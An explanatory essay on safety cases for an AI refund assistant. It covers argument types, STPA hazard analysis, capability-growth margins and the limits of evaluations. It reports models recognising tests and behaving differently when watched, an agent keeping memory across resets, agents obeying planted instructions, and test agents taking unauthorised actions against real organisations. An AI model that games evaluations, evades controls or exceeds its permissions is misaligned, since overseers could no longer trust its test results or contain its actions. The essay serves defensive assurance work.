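Clymer and colleagues sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. They focused on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, but the types also apply to smaller harms.

| Type | What it asserts | In the shop | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting | It cannot write a database command | A more capable model |
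| Control | The model could not cause the harm under the existing restrictions | The order service refuses other people's orders | A route around the restriction, or a flaw in it |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but reliably will not | It ignores planted instructions | An input or situation unlike those in the tests |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | A second model reviews the safety case and approves it | Evidence that the adviser is unreliable |

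They expect developers to rely on these types in roughly this order as AI becomes more powerful. To see why inability comes first and expires first, consider the steps that such an argument needs for the stock database:

1. Testers work out how an unrestricted model could alter the stock.
2. They design simpler tasks that any model capable of doing this would be able to complete.
3. The model fails those tasks even after extra training on them.
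4. It will remain unable to do them for the whole deployment window.
5. The testers are about as good at finding methods as the people and models that might try.

A builder who rents a closed model may be unable to carry out the training in the third step. The fourth step fails as soon as the model is upgraded to a sufficiently capable one, and the fifth gets harder to defend as attackers' tools improve. Testing cannot fill these gaps because it sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains.

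*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) expects control arguments to fail eventually too, because they assume that the testers' best attacks are at least as good as the model's, which is hard to maintain once models match human experts. This is convincing for controls that depend on judgement, such as a guard model or a human reviewer, but less so for the order service, which even a stronger model cannot get past if the code is correct and no other route leads to the records. The shop should therefore state which kind of control its argument relies on.

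A trustworthiness argument could in principle stay valid the longest, because it does not require the model to lack any ability, but nobody can yet make a strong one. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) acknowledges that developers cannot guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. The shop can rely on the model's good behaviour to handle a $35 refund, where it can tolerate some mistakes, but not to protect customers' addresses. A deference argument has the same problem, because someone must first show that the adviser is trustworthy.

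### Finding hazards in one control loop

A safety case covers only the hazards that its writers thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's method for finding hazards, gives them a systematic way to look. As *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* describes it, the analysts work through four steps:

1. They list the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are conditions that would lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances.
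2. They draw the system as a set of controllers, the actions that each controller takes, and the feedback that it receives.
3. For each action, they ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action.

In the shop, one loss is money paid out wrongly, and the hazard is a refund that does not match what the customer is owed. The assistant is the controller, paying refunds is its action, and the order record is its feedback. The third step is to ask four questions about each action, one for each row of this table.

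| Question | Unsafe action | Possible cause | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if the assistant does not act? | It refuses a customer who is owed a refund | It could not open the photograph and did not say so | The harness sends claims with unreadable files to staff |
| What if it acts when it should not? | It repeats a refund that the returns desk paid this morning | The returns desk's records arrive overnight | The monitor asks the payment company about earlier refunds |
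| What if it acts at the wrong time? | It pays before the courier confirms the return | A summary of the conversation left out the instruction to wait | The refund service itself waits for the courier's scan |
| What if it stops too soon or goes on too long? | It goes on paying after staff discover a fraud | Staff have to close conversations one at a time | One switch stops all refunds |

The method finds the double refund even though every part works correctly. The cause in the third row is realistic, since *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) warns that routine summarising can silently drop a safety instruction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that timing and duration errors may be especially hard to handle because AI can act much faster than the people controlling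 it. At 1,000 refunds a day, the assistant pays about 40 in the hour staff spend looking for the switch.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent much like the shop's. The agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar using three tools, which list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker and every tool works.

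Doshi and colleagues derived two exact rules from what the user and the other attendees value. An email may not contain anything private to people other than its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee directly after each change to an event. They described the agent in Alloy, a modelling language whose software searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. The search quickly found leaks of private data without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules.

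This check covered a formal description of the agent, not running software, and it assumes that every tool labels private data correctly. But its result doesn't depend on which model chooses the steps, so it would still hold after a model upgrade. The second rule also shows that some safety rules require an action. The shop could require a confirmation email after every refund, so that customers would find out if someone else had used their account.

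*Systematic Hazard Analysis* applies STPA to an agent that does research inside an AI company. One unsafe action it identifies is storing information in files and recovering it after the harness has reset the agent's memory. In the shop, notes on customers' records also let information survive a reset. The paper concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured discussion may miss. This is plausible, but one worked scenario cannot show how often it happens. The paper also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

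### Keeping the case up to date

According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), traditional safety cases assume that the product is fairly stable, that the evidence is fairly stable, and that people manage changes. Agents undermine all three assumptions because the model, tools and instructions change, AI may select or summarise the evidence, and changes can come faster than anyone can revise the case by hand.

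Several proposals would connect the assurance case to the running system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes recording the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and using monitors to check whether they still hold. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes an earlier method, ReASSURE, that identifies which parts of a case a change affects and uses the cost of new evidence to decide what to renew first.

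The shop can do this with a small program that reads the last column of its safety case. Each night the program tries to exceed a ceiling in a copy of the payment connection, requests one test customer's order while logged in as another, and checks which model answered that day. If the model has changed, the program marks the third claim as unsupported and sends all refunds to staff until they have checked 300 more. The claims about the ceiling and the order service remain valid, so the shop does not have to shut down the whole assistant.

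Such a program can check only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) reviews research on monitoring and concludes that monitoring is necessary but does not replace other evidence. Monitoring may also become less informative. AISI's tests of unreleased models indicate that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

Using AI to maintain the safety case introduces further hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that carry out safety analyses. The hazards it found include an unlogged model call, results silently attributed to different model versions, and a report issued with unresolved errors. A builder that asks a model to rewrite its safety case after each upgrade should keep the tests and their raw results where that model cannot edit them.

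### How much safety margin?

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive the rule that safeguards must match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities at all times. To follow this rule, a builder that reviews its system only occasionally would have to allow for growth in capabilities between reviews.

Suppose the shop reviews its assistant every six months and needs up to three months to make a fix. A dangerous ability that appears just after a review may go unnoticed for six months and remain usable for another three, so the design has to hold for nine months. If capability doubles every d months:

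margin = 2^((months between reviews + months to fix) / d)

At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon doubles 2.5 times in nine months, so the margin is about 5.7 times the present time horizon. Faster reviews and repairs reduce this margin considerably.

| Doubling time | Review every 6 months, fix in 3 | Review every 3 months, fix in 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
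| 4.7 months | 3.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 3.6 months | 5.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.8 months | 32 times | 4.7 times |

If the pace doubled again (last row), a builder on the slower schedule would need nearly six times as much margin, but one on the faster schedule would need only about twice as much.

A quick temporary fix also helps. If one switch can send every refund to staff within minutes, the fixing time drops almost to zero and the margin for a six-monthly review falls from 5.7 to 3.2. The permanent repair can then take three months without leaving the shop exposed.

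The margin applies to protections that depend on a task being difficult. The best models' 50% time horizon is now about one working week and could grow to nearly six weeks in nine months. An attacker may need only a 5% success rate, and at that rate the earlier illustrative curve gives tasks 19 times as long as the 50% horizon, or over 100 weeks of skilled work. Few obstacles in a shop's software would take an expert two years to overcome, so the shop should not count an unlisted web page or an obscure command as protection.

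This estimate is deliberately cautious. Results from companies' own work are far below the benchmark horizons, and AISI's doubling time for hacking tasks was 4.7 months, not 3.6. The margin also applies mainly to other people's models, since the shop decides when to install its own, unless the provider changes it without notice. Limits like the refund ceiling need a margin for delay but not for capability. If nobody checks the accounts over a three-day weekend, the shop must be able to afford $15,000.

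### Testing against a model that does not exist yet

According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), people can only infer the capabilities of future models from those of existing ones. A builder can still learn a good deal about how its system would handle more capable models.

The simplest method is to replace the model with a tester who has the same tools and tries to pay too much, read someone else's order and alter the stock. A program can then send the services many thousands of random or malformed requests. If a limit blocks every forbidden request, it doesn't matter whether next year's model would think of making one. Doshi and colleagues' search in Alloy is a more complete version of this test. Zhou and colleagues used another version, in which they forced an agent to obey a planted instruction.

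To test protections that depend on difficulty, the shop can make today's models artificially stronger. It uses the most capable model it can rent, even if the assistant runs on a cheaper one, and gives it the source code and a map of the network. It also gives the model a large token budget, because AISI has found that compute limits change the results. If the model still fails, testers add one hint at a time. Success after a single hint suggests that a later model may need none, although nobody has established how many months of progress a hint corresponds to.

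Neither method can predict how a future model will behave when it has a choice. A tester cannot imitate how next year's model will interpret the refund policy, so the builder cannot check the third claim in the shop's table until that model exists.

### Limits of the evidence

Benchmarks are hard to use as evidence of safety because they do not agree with one another. Li, Fung and colleagues catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for agents and ran 12 models on four of them. Agreement between the four rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 (p = 0.94), where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means there is no agreement. Four unrelated rankings would score 0.25 on average, so these agreed less than expected by chance.

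The comparison covered only 12 models, so it could have missed some real agreement between the tests. The four tests also covered different risks, including harmful requests, planted instructions and breaking rules to reach a goal, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. Still, a good rank on one test is no evidence about the others, so the safety case should cite only benchmarks that test the failure named in the claim.

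Models also often recognise when they are being tested, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). If they behave better when they do, test results will make them look safer than they are. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reported that the model mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. OpenAI found that training against covert misbehaviour reduced it but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to know it was being tested.

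Evidence is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's written thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another study it cites, similar edits had little or no effect on open-weight models' answers. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the true figure could be higher than 9%.

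For ordinary refund decisions, the shop can compare the assistant's error rate in tests with its error rate in a sample of live cases that staff review afterwards. If the assistant makes mistakes in 1% of test cases and 4% of live ones, the tests are misleading, whether because the model recognised them or because they were too easy. This comparison works poorly for rare harms. A control argument has an advantage there, because the order service refuses a stranger's request whether or not the model detects that it is being monitored.

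Realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests, but they can do real damage. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with open internet access. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, 2026, and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests.

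AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that the institute now controls internet access more tightly, monitors tests while they run, and has reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. AISI has resumed most testing but describes this as only the first phase of the work. The changes address the damage directly, but tighter controls could make tests less realistic. In August, The Next Web (2026) reported that security specialists were debating whether to give sealed test environments some controlled internet access for that reason.

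A sealed environment may not hide the test from an agent either. In April, AISI put the agent OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform, and the agent identified the institute by name despite the precautions. The shop has an easier task because it only has to imitate its own systems. It can use a payment key that moves no money and replay the wording of real complaints with personal details removed.

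### What the model's provider can and cannot show

Providers publish two kinds of document that a builder can use. A system card reports a model's results in tests of ability and safety. A safety framework is a company's policy on which precautions to take at each level of dangerous ability. From these documents, the shop can learn which abilities a new model has demonstrated, how it compares with the previous one and what problems the provider already knows about.

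The frameworks cannot show that the shop's assistant is safe, because they mainly concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control rather than problems with refunds. When *Systematic Hazard Analysis* appeared in 2025, none of them described a systematic way of finding hazards. Even a thorough test of the model misses risks that appear only when it works with particular tools and data, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that somebody has to test it again inside the workflow that will use it. The builder has to do this, because nobody else has that workflow.

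| Question | What the provider can show | What the builder has to show |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model able to do? | Abilities that it demonstrated in tests, which are a minimum | Whether it can perform the shop's forbidden actions |
| How often does it obey planted instructions? | A rate in the provider's own harness | A rate with the shop's tools and messages |
| Can one customer see another's order? | Nothing | Tests of the order service |
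| Is this still the model that was tested? | Version names and notices of changes | Its own logs and a daily check |

Independent tests can correct a provider's account. In September, for example, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. The lack of an outside report on a new model is therefore not evidence that the model is safe.

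The provider and the builder should each be responsible for what they can change. The provider trains the model, so it should answer for the training, report known dangers honestly and give notice of changes. The builder decides what the model can access and what happens when the model is wrong. Customers will usually hold the builder responsible first, as Air Canada found when a tribunal held it responsible for its chatbot's promises. The shop can ask its provider for dated versions, warning before versions are retired and prompt reports of incidents. If the provider refuses, the shop can still rely on its refund ceiling and its order service for six months at a time, but it should treat its evidence about the model as valid only until the next daily check.
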